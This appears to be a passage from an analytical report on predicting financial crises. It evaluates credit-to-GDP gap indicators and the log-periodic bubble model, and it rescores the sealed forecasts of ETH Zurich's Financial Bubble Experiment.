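Drehmann and Yetman (2021), in *Which Credit Gap Is Better at Predicting Financial Crises?*, accepted the criticisms but replied that a measure should be judged by whether it predicts crises. They compared the rival gaps on data for 41 economies from 1970 to 2017, calculating each from past quarters only. This largely answers the point about revisions, because a gap calculated this way is useful if it predicts crises, even if a later calculation would give a different number. The test was not quite real-time, since they used today's versions of the data rather than the ones officials had.

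Hamilton's method did poorly when Drehmann and his co-author estimated it separately for each country. During a long boom, as in the United States in the early 2000s, the regression's forecasts come to include rapid credit growth, so the error term stays small. When they estimated one set of coefficients for all countries, the method did slightly better than the standard gap, with one extra correct quarter in ten years. Both researchers work at the BIS, and Drehmann helped to develop the standard gap, but their comparison still reports this small advantage for Hamilton's method.

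Every version of the gap gave the wrong signal about 30% of the time. Drehmann and Yetman cite an estimate that crises occur once every 20 to 25 years. With a three-year warning period, an official who never issued a warning would be wrong only 12% to 15% of the time. The gap is therefore worth using only if missing a crisis is much worse than raising a false alarm, as most people who lived through 2008 would probably agree it is.

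Another objection, raised by Rafael Repullo and Jesús Saurina in 2011, is that the ratio of credit to GDP rises when the economy shrinks, even if nobody has borrowed more. A regulator who followed the credit-to-GDP gap would then ask banks for more capital in a recession. Measuring credit per person avoids this problem, but Drehmann and Yetman found that it predicts crises less well.

After a very large boom, the credit gap can stay negative for years because the boom pushes up the trend. Spain's gap was −50.7 in June 2017 and still −26.8 at the end of 2025, according to Funcas' *Cuando el crédito se adelanta a las crisis* (2026). Spanish credit would have to rise by about 36% of GDP relative to trend before the gap crossed 9. Spain's central bank considers the measure inadequate on its own and publishes another, which stood at −2.4. Researchers are still looking for better trends, and *Measuring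 the credit gap* (Kishor and Nguyen, 2025) combines several, giving more weight to those that have forecast best. The methods in the 2021 comparison performed so similarly that large gains from a better trend seem unlikely.

### How the gap became a policy trigger

In 2010 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, introduced the countercyclical capital buffer as part of its Basel III rules. Banks must build up this extra capital when credit is growing too fast and may use it when conditions worsen. The committee's guide ties the size of the buffer to the credit-to-GDP gap. The buffer is zero when the gap is below 2 percentage points, then rises linearly to 2.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets when the gap reaches 10 points.

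The guide is a starting point from which regulators can depart. The committee knew about the problem with GDP and wanted officials to consider other information. Laeven and Valencia attribute the absence of a wave of banking crises during the pandemic to buffers that regulators can release, other reforms and emergency support. The buffer's role is still unsettled. In June, Regulation Asia's *Hong Kong Monetary Authority* (2026) page carried a report that policymakers around the world were reconsidering it and that Asian regulators were reaching different conclusions.

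This official role makes the gap's predictions harder to evaluate. Before 2010, the gap was used mainly in research. Since then, a high reading has been a reason for regulators to make banks safer, so a country with a high gap may be less likely to have a crisis than the historical record implies. Aldasoro and colleagues wrote in 2018 that new regulation should have made financial systems more resilient, even if it had not stopped the usual signs of a boom from appearing.

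### What happened to the economies flagged in 2018

The BIS study also applied its thresholds to data for June 2017. Both the gap and the debt service ratio were above their thresholds in Canada (with a gap of 9.6), China (16.7) and Hong Kong (30.7). Switzerland's gap was also above 9. Other indicators flagged Russia, Turkey, South Korea, Thailand and Norway.

Laeven and Valencia recorded no new crisis in any of these nine economies in the years to 2025, so under the three-year rule all the flags were false alarms. If each of the four flagged gaps had meant a 50% chance of crisis, and the four cases were independent, the probability of no crisis would have been about 6%. With a 17% chance each, it would have been 47%. The four cases fit the lower figure better, but they are too few to show which figure is right, especially as economies tend to get into trouble together.

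None of those new crises occurred in the 42 economies in the BIS sample, so any warning the gap gave in that period was bound to be a false alarm. The period provides no evidence on whether the gap would have been high before a crisis.

**Hong Kong** had the largest gap and later the clearest property slump. Inflation-adjusted house prices fell by 15% in the year to September 2024, according to CEIC's *Hong Kong SAR, China Real Residential Property Price Index Growth*. CEIC's *Hong Kong SAR, China Private Debt* shows that private debt fell from a peak of 227% of GDP in June 2021 to 190% in September 2025. AMRO's *Annual Consultation Report Hong Kong, China 2026* found that by 2026 housing had begun to recover but commercial property remained weak.

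Hong Kong's banks coped with the property slump. Problem loans were 2.01% of all loans at the end of 2025, and banks' capital was 25.1% of risk-weighted assets, according to GRC Report's *Hong Kong Banks Enter 2026 on Solid Footing*. Problem loans had peaked at 7.43% in 1999, after the Asian financial crisis, China Daily (2026) reported. The credit indicator's warning was arguably right about property but early, since the slump began about four years after the reading.

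Policy may also have averted a crisis. Hong Kong's monetary authority had limited the size of mortgages for years, and by January 2019 it had raised the countercyclical buffer to the full 2.5%, most of which it later released. The buffer can hardly have decided the outcome, because it was small compared with the capital that banks held anyway. The mortgage limits are more likely to have made the difference, because they left borrowers with more of their own money to lose before the banks lost any. But much of this policy was in place before the BIS published its warning, so the BIS deserves little credit for it.

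**China** was already trying to reduce financial risk, and its gap had peaked at 28.9 in March 2016, BNN (2018) reported. The gap had fallen to −8.7 by the end of 2019, according to *China Credit-to-GDP Gap*, a page from the data aggregator Convextrade. In 2020 the authorities restricted borrowing by property developers. The developer Evergrande defaulted the following year, and house prices began a long fall.

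The Chinese government took over one failing lender, Baoshang Bank, in 2019, and several small rural banks froze deposits in 2022, but the large banks kept operating. The flag was therefore a false alarm about a banking crisis but a reasonable, though early, warning about property. It is also possible that a banking crisis was averted, although the restrictions on developers helped bring on the property slump. Because the state controls the main banks, it is hard to tell whether China avoided a crisis or spread one over many years. Laeven and Valencia note that policy can delay losses or transfer them to others. Funcas puts China's gap at −7.7 for the end of 2025 but advises caution because the country built up so much debt over the previous decade. A gap can close because borrowers repay their debt or because the trend rises to the level of credit.

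Canada was only just over the threshold, and its gap had fallen to 4.5 by December 2019. It jumped to 19.9 a year later and dropped to −12.4 by June 2022, according to Convextrade's *Global Credit Gap*. Debt does not normally rise and fall that fast, but GDP collapsed in the lockdowns of 2020 and then rebounded with high inflation. The second breach illustrates the flaw that Repullo and Saurina described, and no crisis followed it either.

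Canadian regulators had extended a stress test to uninsured mortgages in January 2018, so that borrowers had to show they could afford higher interest rates. Rates rose sharply in 2022 and house prices fell, but the banks stayed sound. The stress test probably helped, but the reading was so close to the threshold that a false alarm is the simplest explanation. According to the BIS study, the threshold can shift by a few percentage points depending on the method.

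China and Hong Kong both had current account surpluses, which may also explain why no banking crisis followed the warnings there. Davis, Mack and colleagues (2014) found that rising private debt adds little to the risk of a crisis when a country's current account is in balance, but a lot when the country has a large deficit and is in effect borrowing from abroad. A credit threshold that is the same for every country does not account for this difference.

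### Bank failures without a credit boom

The credit indicators did not predict the American bank failures of March 2023. The US gap had been negative in 2017, and the newsletter Sovereign Vibe reported that most countries' gaps were negative in 2022, without listing the United States among the exceptions. Switzerland was one of the exceptions, and the BIS had flagged it five years before Credit Suisse failed. That hardly counts as a correct prediction, because the three-year period had ended and Credit Suisse was a global bank whose troubles had little to do with how much Swiss households and companies owed.

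Under the scoring rule, the lack of a warning for the United States was correct, because the failures did not amount to a systemic crisis. But a country's total debt does not show how easily depositors can leave a single bank, so these indicators cannot detect the kind of danger that Silicon Valley Bank faced. About 90% of its deposits were above the insured limit, and customers withdrew nearly a quarter of all deposits in a single day.

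Data on individual banks are more promising. *Failing Banks* (2025) uses each US bank's condition to estimate its chance of failing in the following year, with a model fitted only to earlier data. The average estimate was a good predictor of the share of banks that failed, including in major crises, in records going back to the nineteenth century. But the forecasts cover only the next year, so they give regulators much less warning than a credit boom does.

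At the end of 2025, the gap was below 9 in all ten economies that Funcas lists. Japan's was the highest, at 6.8, and that of the United States was −11.5. The European Central Bank's warning is about share prices, which the gap does not measure. In the red-zone study, a boom in share prices was most dangerous when business debt was also rising fast. American private debt has fallen relative to GDP, according to the Federal Reserve's figures.

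## How does the log-periodic model claim to date the end of a bubble?

The log-periodic model gives a date for the end of a bubble from past prices alone, whereas credit indicators can at best identify dangerous years. The physicist Didier Sornette developed it in the 1990s with Anders Johansen and Olivier Ledoit, and many papers call it the Johansen-Ledoit-Sornette model. Sornette and Johansen (2001) recount in *Significance of log-periodic precursors to financial crashes* that Sornette found the pattern behind the model while trying to predict when pressure tanks for Europe's Ariane rockets would fail. In 1996, two groups independently suggested that stock markets show the same pattern before a crash, one including Sornette and the other James Feigenbaum, who later became one of the model's main critics.

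Sornette and Cauwels (2014), in *Financial bubbles*, define a bubble by the shape of the price curve, as growth whose percentage rate keeps rising, so the model avoids the dispute over what an asset is really worth. A price that gains 10% every year could in principle do so for decades, but one that gains 10%, then 20%, then 40% cannot go on like that for long. However, this definition leaves out an asset that is badly overpriced but rising at a steady rate.

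### From imitation to a rising price

*Predicting Financial Crashes Using Discrete Scale Invariance* (Johansen, Sornette and Ledoit, 1999) starts with traders who copy one another. Each trader either buys or sells, and tends to follow the majority of the colleagues he talks to, though his choice is partly random. When imitation is weak, buyers and sellers roughly balance. As it strengthens, larger groups agree, until at a critical strength a small disturbance can swing the whole market. A crash happens when nearly everyone decides to sell at once.

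Because chance plays a part, the model gives only a hazard rate, *h*(*t*), the probability per unit of time that a crash happens now if it has not happened yet. As imitation nears its critical strength, this rate rises ever faster, in proportion to (*tc* − *t*)ᵐ⁻¹, where *tc* is the critical time, the most likely date for the bubble to end, and *m* is a number between 0 and 1.

The market also contains rational traders, who know about the danger and hold the asset only if its price rises fast enough to compensate them for the risk. Suppose a crash would wipe out 20% of the price and has a 1% chance of happening in the next month. The price must then rise by about 0.2% that month if there is no crash. If the chance is 10%, the price must rise by about 2%. In general, the growth rate before a crash is *κh*(*t*), where *κ* is the share of the price that a crash would destroy. The price therefore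 rises faster as the danger grows, so a forecaster can use it to infer the hazard rate *h*(*t*), which nobody can observe.

Kirill Ilinski objected that the model assumes an expected return of zero, even though people buy into a bubble because they expect to gain. Johansen and his co-authors replied that the zero is an average over all outcomes, including a crash. Traders who stay in the market gain as long as no crash happens.

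Adding up the growth over time gives a smooth, accelerating curve, ln *p*(*t*) = *A* + *B*(*tc* − *t*)ᵐ. The oscillations need a further assumption. Johansen and colleagues suppose that traders form a hierarchy of groups within groups, so that imitation spreads in spurts as it moves from one level to the next. Zhou and Sornette, in *A case study of speculative financial bubbles*, also offer a different explanation, in which investors who follow trends compete with investors who look for good value, and both react with a delay. Either way, the full formula is

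ln *p*(*t*) = *A* + *B*(*tc* − *t*)ᵐ + *C*(*tc* − *t*)ᵐ cos(*ω* ln(*tc* − *t*) − *φ*).

The ranges in the table come from Filimonov and Sornette (2011), in *A Stable and Robust Calibration Scheme of the Log-Periodic Power Law Model*.

| Parameter | Meaning | Accepted as a bubble |
|---|---|---|
| *tc* | Critical time | After the last price in the data |
| *A* | Logarithm of the price expected at the critical time | Any value |
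| *B* | Size of the accelerating rise | Below 0 |
| *m* | How sharply growth accelerates | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| *C* | Size of the oscillations | Between −1 and 1 |
| *ω* | How quickly the oscillations follow one another | 6 to 13 |
| *φ* | Shifts the oscillations earlier or later | Any value |

*B* is negative because the price has to rise as (*tc* − *t*)ᵐ shrinks towards the end of the bubble. If *m* is 0.5, the growth rate doubles every time the remaining time falls to a quarter of its previous value. In theory, *m* must lie between 0 and 1, since a negative value would send the price to infinity and a value above 1 would slow growth. The narrower range for *m* and the range for *ω* come from past bubbles.

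The crash can come before the critical time, and there must be some chance that it never comes. If a crash were certain, traders would sell just before it, others would sell before them, and the bubble would unravel. In the model, every rational trader knows the critical time but cannot profit on average from knowing it.

The model also applies only to crashes that grow out of a bubble, not to those set off by outside news. Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2011) say in *Clarifications to Questions and Criticisms on the Johansen-Ledoit-Sornette Financial Bubble Model* that about two thirds of crashes grow out of a bubble. The counts they cite give a somewhat lower share, with 25 of 49 extreme market falls, or 19 of 31 for the main world indices alone.

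### Reading a date from the peaks

The model can give a date because its oscillations get closer together as the critical time approaches. The cosine returns to the same point whenever *ω* ln(*tc* − *t*) changes by 2π, so the time left until the critical time shrinks by a constant factor, *λ* = exp(2π/*ω*), from each peak to the next. With *ω* = 2π, the factor is about 2.72. If one peak comes 200 days before the critical time, the next ones come about 74, 27 and 10 days before it. Over the accepted range of *ω*, from 6 to 13, the factor falls from 2.85 to 1.62.

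A forecaster estimates the critical time from the gaps between earlier peaks. Suppose the first three peaks fall on days 0, 126 and 173. The gaps are 126 and 47 days, so they shrink by a factor *λ* of about 2.7. The time remaining after the latest peak is the latest gap divided by (*λ* − 1), or roughly 27 days, which puts the critical time at about day 200. If noise shifts the apparent date of the third peak by five days, the estimate moves to about day 214 if the peak seems later, or about day 188 if it seems earlier.

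Random price movements can also look like one or two waves. Zhou and Sornette say that three are generally enough to rule out most kinds of noise at the 95% level. With *ω* = 2π, the data must begin about 20 times as far from the critical time as they end to contain three waves. A forecast made 30 days ahead therefore needs nearly 600 days of bubble data, and one made six months ahead needs nearly ten years. A higher *ω* shortens these periods, but the model can generally warn only late in a bubble.

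### Why so many curves fit

To fit the model, researchers choose a start and an end date for the data and look for the seven parameters that minimise the sum of squared differences between the curve and the logarithm of the price. For any given values of *tc*, *m*, *ω* and *φ*, ordinary regression gives the best *A*, *B* and *C* directly. The other four require a search, which is difficult because many quite different combinations each fit better than any similar combination. A program that improves the fit in small steps will stop at the first of these it reaches. Early researchers used search methods that explore more widely, but these could not guarantee the best answer either.

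Filimonov and Sornette made the search much easier by rewriting the cosine. With *C*₁ = *C* cos *φ* and *C*₂ = *C* sin *φ*, the last term of the formula becomes

(*tc* − *t*)ᵐ [*C*₁ cos(*ω* ln(*tc* − *t*)) + *C*₂ sin(*ω* ln(*tc* − *t*))].

Regression now supplies four parameters, so only *tc*, *m* and *ω* need a search. The two researchers tried this on six-month stretches of the Shanghai index between 1999 and 2011. For any given critical time, they never found more than three competing solutions within the accepted ranges, and most stretches that qualified as bubbles had only one. They also recommended finding the best fit for each possible critical time to show how much the fit worsens as the date moves. Their method is still used, for example in *Universal Dynamics of Financial Bubbles in Isolated Markets* (2025), a study of Iranian shares.

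The new method finds the best curve more reliably, but it doesn't change the set of possible curves or add information to the data. Brée, Challet and Peirano (2010) showed in *Prediction accuracy and sloppiness of log-periodic functions* that some combinations of parameters can change a great deal with hardly any effect on the fit. For the 834 days before the 1987 crash in Hong Kong's Hang Seng index, the error was about a billion times more sensitive to some combinations than to others, and the critical time was among the parameters that affected the fit least. A later end date with slightly shifted waves can produce almost the same curve over the period for which prices exist.

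To estimate the likely errors, Brée and colleagues generated 1,000 artificial price series from the log-periodic formula and added noise like that of 1987. Starting 60 trading days before the end, the average estimate of the critical time was about right. But a real forecaster has only one series, and the standard deviation of a single estimate was about half the remaining time. With 60 trading days to go, a 95% range would run from almost zero to nearly 120 trading days ahead.

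The researchers give an 80% range of a third of the remaining time on either side, which appears to be a mistake. For normally distributed errors of this size, the range should be nearly two thirds on either side, or from about 22 to 98 days ahead. Real forecasts are probably even less accurate, because these artificial prices followed the formula exactly and the researchers chose the 1987 crash because the formula fits it unusually well.

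Brée and colleagues also fitted real prices without the oscillations and found that the estimate of the critical time became only slightly less precise. Sornette and Johansen had argued that the oscillations improve the estimate significantly because the curve can lock on to them. If Brée and colleagues are right, the oscillations, which are the model's most distinctive feature, contribute little to its main purpose of dating the end of a bubble.

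Sornette's group has tried to deal with the uncertainty by fitting the curve many times, moving the start and end of the data each time. In 2001 Sornette and Johansen required an alarm to come from a cluster of acceptable fits, so that a small change in the dates would not reverse it. Later confidence indicators give the share of data windows in which the fitted curve meets the accepted conditions. If 40 of 100 windows qualify, the indicator reads 40%, which does not mean a 40% chance of a crash. Using many windows protects against a single lucky fit, but the windows overlap heavily, so they are far from independent evidence.

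Brée and colleagues had a similar objection to the date ranges forecasters produce by varying the window. The dates vary because the data hardly determine them, and their spread need not match the true uncertainty. *Modified Profile Likelihood Inference and Interval Forecast* (2016) instead uses a formal statistical method to give a range for the end of the bubble. This range is more defensible, but it still depends on the formula being right.

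### Does the mechanism hold?

The theory predicts that the expected price never falls during a bubble, because the probability of a crash cannot be negative. This is easy to check, since the fitted curve represents the expected price. Actual prices can dip because of random noise, but the curve should not. *Testing for financial crashes using the Log Periodic Power Law model* (Brée and Joseph, 2013) found that the curve did fall at times in 18 of 30 cases that Sornette and Johansen had published.

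Sornette and colleagues called this criticism "well taken and convincing". They suggested that some bubbles may obey the condition while others do not, and noted that most current research imposes it when fitting the curve. But if a bubble can break the condition and still count as a bubble, the formula describes a shape that some bubbles have, and the idea that traders demand payment for risk no longer explains that shape.

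The condition is also much stricter than the range for *C* in the table. It requires the ratio of *C* to *B*, ignoring signs, to be no more than *m*/√(*m*² + *ω*²). With *m* = 0.5 and *ω* = 2π, the oscillations can be at most about 8% as large as the main term. The curve then alternates between faster and slower growth without real peaks, which makes the oscillations harder to tell from noise. Brée and Joseph cite a test by Graf von Bothmer and Meister on the Dow Jones index from 1912 to 2000. A rule that included the condition gave a warning in only 65 of the 229 three-year windows that preceded a crash within a year.

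Brée and Joseph then fitted the formula to the Hang Seng from 1970 to 2008. They defined a crash as a fall of at least 25% within 60 weekdays from a peak that was the highest point in about a year, and found 11. In seven of these, the best-fitting curve had *m* and *ω* within the ranges from earlier studies. The curve for the bubble that ended in October 2007 also gave the right day, though the researchers already knew where the peak was.

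Seven passes out of 11 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Sornette and Johansen had already studied eight of these crashes before the ranges became established. Six of those eight passed, but of the three crashes they had not used, in 1981, 2000 and 2007, only the 2007 crash did. The ranges also differ between papers. Brée and Joseph accepted values of *ω* from about 4.8 to 7.9, but only the 1997 fit among the seven would fall within Filimonov and Sornette's range of 6 to 13. This comparison is rough, because Brée and Joseph mostly fitted the price itself and not its logarithm.

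Even the model's originators have disagreed about the ranges. *The US 2000-2003 Market Descent* records that Johansen objected when Sornette and a co-author stopped requiring *m* to be below 1. A fixed range can filter out meaningless fits, but if researchers can change it between studies, a fit that falls within it is weak evidence of a bubble.

In the earlier Hang Seng studies, Sornette and Johansen also had to choose when each bubble began. They normally used the lowest point since the previous crash, but in four of the eight cases they moved the start later, once by more than three years. Brée and Joseph thought some of these changes sensible and others hard to explain. A forecaster working in real time would have to choose the start without knowing when the crash would come.

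### The argument over 1987

Feigenbaum (2001), in *A Statistical Analysis of Log-Periodic Precursors to Financial Crashes*, tested the model's best-known case, the American crash of October 1987. He looked for the oscillations in the daily changes of the S&P 500 index because he distrusted curves fitted to price levels. Each day's price is the previous day's price plus a small change, so a few chance rises followed by a few chance falls can look like a wave.

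With data from January 1980 to September 1987, the evidence for oscillations was borderline, as one of 20 simulated random walks produced an effect at least as strong. With data ending in June 1986, five of 20 did, and the best fit put the critical time in that same month, 16 months before the crash. With only 20 simulations, these proportions are rough.

He also showed that a good fit is weak evidence of a coming crash or its date. Two curves fitted prices up to September 1987 about equally well, but one put the critical time at 30 September and the other at 14 November. The formula also fitted prices well over the year and a half before a 0.84% fall in December 1985, which he had picked at random from among small falls.

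Sornette and Johansen replied that they would have rejected several of these fits. The curve for 1985 had an *m* of 3.53, and the one ending on 30 September 1987 had an *m* above 1 and an *ω* of only about 2.2. They also thought it naive to leave out the final year, since in their theory the signal is strongest near the critical time. This is a fair defence, but it confirms that the model is of little use to a regulator who needs a year to act. Their rules were also hard for anyone else to apply, because Sornette and Johansen were "obviously not going to divulge" their forecasting technique.

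The researchers pointed to two tests of their own. In one, they fitted the model to 50 randomly chosen 400-week stretches of the Dow Jones index between 1910 and 1996. Six gave good fits with parameters in the required range, and each of the six came before one of the crashes of 1929, 1962 and 1987. This is probably the best evidence for the model in the exchange. But the researchers had taken the range from their fits to 1929 and 1987, so only 1962, a slow decline they had not known about, was a discovery. In the other test, they simulated 1,000 series with GARCH, a standard model in which calm and turbulent periods cluster, and only two passed.

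In a rejoinder, *More on A Statistical Analysis of Log-Periodic Precursors to Financial Crashes* (2001), Feigenbaum answered that the simulations ruled out just one of countless ways prices might behave. He added that the argument about the missing year assumes the crash was a critical point, which was the question at issue. He also objected that the model has a single rational trader, while a real market has many, and nobody had shown that a log-periodic bubble could survive if each of them weighed the risks differently. Sornette and Johansen had treated them all as one average trader, which Feigenbaum called circular because it is valid only if such a bubble can exist.

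### Are crashes critical transitions?

As they approach a tipping point, many systems also recover more and more slowly from small disturbances, like a marble in a bowl that is becoming flatter. Researchers call this critical slowing down, and have found it in records of past climate shifts and in experiments on lakes and microbes.

The mathematics suggests a way to look for it in markets. Let *x* be the distance of a system from its normal state, and suppose that

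d*x* = −*αx* d*t* + *σ* d*W*,

where *α* is the speed of recovery, *σ* is the size of random shocks and d*W* is the random part. The variance of *x* is then *σ*²/2*α*, and the correlation between its values at two moments a time *s* apart is exp(−*αs*). When recovery slows, *α* falls, and both the variance and the correlation rise. When the shocks grow but recovery does not slow, only the variance rises.

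In *Lack of Critical Slowing Down* (2016), Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues measured variance and day-to-day correlation in three American and two European share indices before major crashes, including those of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008. For each crash, they took about four years of daily prices up to the peak and removed the long-term trend. Variance rose before the crashes, most clearly in the Dow, while day-to-day correlation showed a weak trend or none. They concluded that the markets had not been close to a tipping point and that growing shocks had probably caused the crashes.

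This counts against the general idea that crashes are critical transitions, but it does not directly refute the log-periodic model. In that model the critical point lies in traders' opinions, while competition among rational traders keeps price changes largely unpredictable, so slower recovery might not show up in prices. Other researchers still treat crashes as critical transitions. *Flickering in Information Spreading Precedes Critical Transitions in Financial Markets* (2019), for example, looks for warnings in the changing structure of networks. Guttal and colleagues also mention a study that reported slowing down in American housing data before 2008, though they were unsure how robust it was.

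Rising variance might itself serve as a warning, but it does not give a date. In 115 years of Dow data, Guttal and colleagues found 16 strong signals. Nine came before a crash or a smaller crisis, and seven were false alarms. Their scoring is generous in places, since one of the hits ended in May 1927, more than two years before the crash of 1929, and another began over four years before the dot-com crash of 2000. But they count a signal from November 1959 to April 1961 as a false alarm, although Sornette and Johansen regard the decline of 1962 as a crash.

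## How have log-periodic predictions fared when scored?

A run of correct forecasts would be a good reason to use the log-periodic model even if the theory behind it is doubtful, and Sornette and his co-authors believe they have produced one. *Bubble Diagnosis and Prediction* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2009), a study of two bubbles in Chinese shares, lists successes in British housing in 2004, American housing in 2006, oil in 2008 and Chinese shares in 2007 and 2009.

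A list of successful forecasts is not enough to judge the group's record, because it does not show how many forecasts the group made. Sornette's team scans thousands of price series. If it made many forecasts and people later discussed the ones that came true, the list would look impressive even if the model were useless. This could happen without any dishonesty, because correct forecasts attract more attention than wrong ones.

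It is also unclear which outcomes should count as a correct prediction. In the model, a bubble can end in a crash, a slow decline or a plateau, and Yan, Woodard and Sornette (2010) estimate in *Diagnosis and Prediction of Tipping Points in Financial Markets* that about a third of bubbles end gently. Forecasters therefore usually predict a "change of regime". An unusually fast price rise almost always slows eventually, so a generous reader can count nearly any outcome as a change of regime.

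### Sealing forecasts in advance

In November 2009 the Financial Crisis Observatory, Sornette's group at the university ETH Zurich, began an experiment to test whether it could identify bubbles before they ended, and whether it could forecast the end better than chance. In *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2010) argued that the test required forecasts made in advance, because researchers constantly adjust their methods and can easily fit them to past events.

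The team kept each forecast in a secret file and posted only the file's digital fingerprint in a public archive that records upload dates. A fingerprint is a string of letters and numbers that a standard program calculates from the file. Any change to the file produces a different string, and nobody can work out the contents from the string alone. About six months later the team released the files, and anyone could recalculate the fingerprints to check that the forecasts had not changed.

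The method fails if someone can make two different files with the same fingerprint, which is a known weakness of MD5, the program the team first used. A dishonest forecaster could prepare two such files with different forecasts and later reveal the better one. Four days later, after people raised concerns, the team added fingerprints from a stronger program. A forecaster could also seal dozens of files and open only the ones with good forecasts. To prevent this, the team listed every fingerprint in each new version of its paper and promised to reveal all the forecasts.

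The team gave liability, ethics and speculation as its reasons for keeping the forecasts secret. A sealed forecast cannot warn investors, but it also makes a better test, because investors cannot react to it and the forecast therefore cannot cause or prevent the fall it predicts.

The team did not define success beforehand, though it admitted that doing so would have been ideal. It also sealed only forecasts it was confident in, so the experiment could produce hits and false alarms but not misses.

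### The first four forecasts

For each forecast, the team made many fits to the prices and to artificial variations of them, and took a critical time from each fit. The 20th to 80th percentiles of these dates formed one window, which the team treated as having a 60% chance of containing the end of the bubble. The 5th to 95th percentiles formed a wider window, which the team treated as having a 90% chance.

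These percentages are shares of fitted curves, and Brée and colleagues had warned that the spread of such curves might not match the true uncertainty. The stated method also excluded any curve that put the end of the bubble more than six months away. The percentages are therefore based on the assumption that the bubble will end soon, which is part of what the experiment was meant to test.

**Brazilian shares.** The team expected the rise in the IBOVESPA, Brazil's main share index, to end between 19 October and 17 December 2009. The index stopped climbing and began to move sideways. The proportion of days on which it rose, measured over 90 days, peaked at 65% in the middle of the window and then fell to about 50%. The team counted the forecast as a success because the index had stopped rising in time. But the largest fall, of 11% in 30 days, came about two weeks after the window closed. The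 index was still below its peak of May 2008, so the "bubble" was at least partly a recovery from the global crisis.

**Corporate bonds.** The second forecast was for a Merrill Lynch index of bonds issued by non-financial companies in the euro area. The evidence for a bubble was thin from the start, as only 11 of the 619 stretches of data the team tested gave an acceptable fit, compared with 69 of 212 for Brazil. The index's growth slowed from 20% a year to 9.1% a year in August and September 2009. Its largest fall after the forecast was 0.7%.

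The team concluded that there had been a bubble but that it had ended shortly before the forecast. It noted that both windows began before the publication date, so the model had allowed for an end before publication. However, the slowdown came before even the wider window opened on 11 October. The team also said that a "bubble index" it had developed since would have ruled out this forecast. The index may be an improvement, but it needed testing on new cases because the team already knew how this one had turned out.

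**Gold** was the clearest success. The price fell by 13% in 68 days, mostly in the first 20, and the fall began well inside the narrower window. The wider window was easier to hit because it lasted almost 11 months, although the stated method set a limit of six. It ended four months after the team announced its results.

Cotton futures, which the team added in December 2009, fell by 12% in 32 days. The fall began inside the window, but cotton had had similar falls in the previous year, and the price soon recovered most of the way to its earlier trend. The team called this a partial success or failure and concluded that the bubble was still growing.

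A press article supplied by ETH Zurich, also called *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, was more favourable than the team's own report. It said that all four assets had shown a clear regime shift, although the team had written that cotton had not. It also dated the first three forecasts to 23 November instead of 2 November, gave the wider windows a probability of 95%, and moved the end of Brazil's narrower window from 2009 to 2010. The dates in the table below come from the original forecasts.

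### A strict score and a loose one

Under a strict rule, a forecast is a hit if a fall of at least 10% begins inside the wider window. A loose rule also counts smaller falls and slowdowns that begin inside the window.

| | Narrower window | Wider window | Largest later fall | Strict score | Loose score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazilian shares | 27 Oct–29 Nov 2009 | 19 Oct–17 Dec 2009 | 11% | False alarm | Hit |
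| Corporate bonds | 27 Oct 2009–16 Jan 2010 | 11 Oct 2009–9 Feb 2010 | 0.7% | False alarm | False alarm |
| Gold | 5 Nov 2009–25 Feb 2010 | 13 Oct 2009–7 Sep 2010 | 13% | Hit | Hit |
| Cotton | 31 Dec 2009–16 Mar 2010 | 5 Dec 2009–9 Apr 2010 | 12% | Hit | Hit |

The strict rule gives two hits out of four and the loose rule gives three. Also counting a change shortly before the window, as in the press article, gives four. Requiring a fall of 20% gives none. The team had said it was looking for moderate corrections because great crashes are too rare to test a method on within an academic career. This is reasonable, but moderate corrections are also much easier to predict by luck.

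Two of the three falls of more than 10% began inside the wider windows, about as many as would be expected by chance. If each fall had begun on a random day between the last price the team used and 27 April 2010, when its follow-up data ended, an average of 2.1 would have begun inside those windows. Gold's wider window covered that whole period, cotton's covered 86% of it and Brazil's covered 27%.

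The narrower windows are a harder test. They covered 62% of the period for gold, 60% for cotton and 17% for Brazil, so random dates would score 1.4 hits on average. Gold's fall began inside its window, and cotton's seems to have done so too. Random dates would score at least two hits about 45% of the time. This calculation takes the falls as given, so it tests only the timing. The model might still have picked out assets that were unusually likely to fall, but four cases are too few to show that.

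Forecasts are even more likely to succeed by chance under the loose rule. The team looked for a change of regime in three measures: the largest fall, the share of rising days and the rate of growth. If each independently had an even chance of showing a change in a random window, at least one would do so 88% of the time. The measures overlap, which lowers that figure. But the team chose assets that had recently been rising unusually fast, and such assets tend to slow down whether or not they are in a bubble.

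In the Swissinfo article *Test may burst myth around financial bubbles*, Basel University economist Silvio Borner said that Sornette had good points about the failures of standard theory but had claimed too much. Borner's main concern was timing, because an investor who bets against a bubble too early can lose everything. Sornette said in the same article that predicting the end might be secondary if one could identify a bubble while it was growing. That position is sensible for a regulator, but it gives up on timing the end, which is the model's main claimed advantage over other warnings.

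### The later rounds

The second volume of *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (Sornette, Woodard and colleagues, 2010) covered seven assets, using data up to 12 May 2010. Three of them, cotton, gold and oil, had no end date. The other four had windows:

| | Narrower window, 2010 | Wider window, 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Palladium | 5 June–5 July | 16 May–22 July |
| Platinum | 2 June–4 August | 23 May–16 September |
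| Nasdaq share index | 5 July–12 August | 28 May–19 August |
| US property shares | 18 May–16 July | 13 May–22 August |

Within days of counting the end of a gold bubble as a success in the first round, the team listed gold as a bubble again. This casts some doubt on that success, although the two forecasts don't strictly conflict, because the earlier one used the price in dollars and the later one used the price in Swiss francs. But the choice of currency gives a forecaster another way to find a bubble, or to find that one has ended.

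The team revealed the names and windows on 1 November 2010 and said that it had put its final analysis on its website. The published volume contains the predictions but no scores for them.

The third volume of *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (2010) was a much larger round, with sealed forecasts for 27 assets, 25 of them with windows. The forecasts were to be opened on 2 May 2011.

Twenty-five dated forecasts may amount to far fewer independent tests, because assets often fall together. If 20 of the assets fell in a single market correction, for example, a forecaster who was right about that correction would be right about most of the list, and the round would contain only about six separate tests. The credit indicators have the same problem, because their record depends heavily on the 2008 crisis.

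The experiment's most useful contribution was sealing its forecasts, which kept the team from quietly dropping bad ones and made it possible for outsiders to rescore the first round. It would have been better if the team had also fixed the size of the fall, the currency and the comparison with chance before sealing, and left the scoring to someone outside the team.

### The public successes

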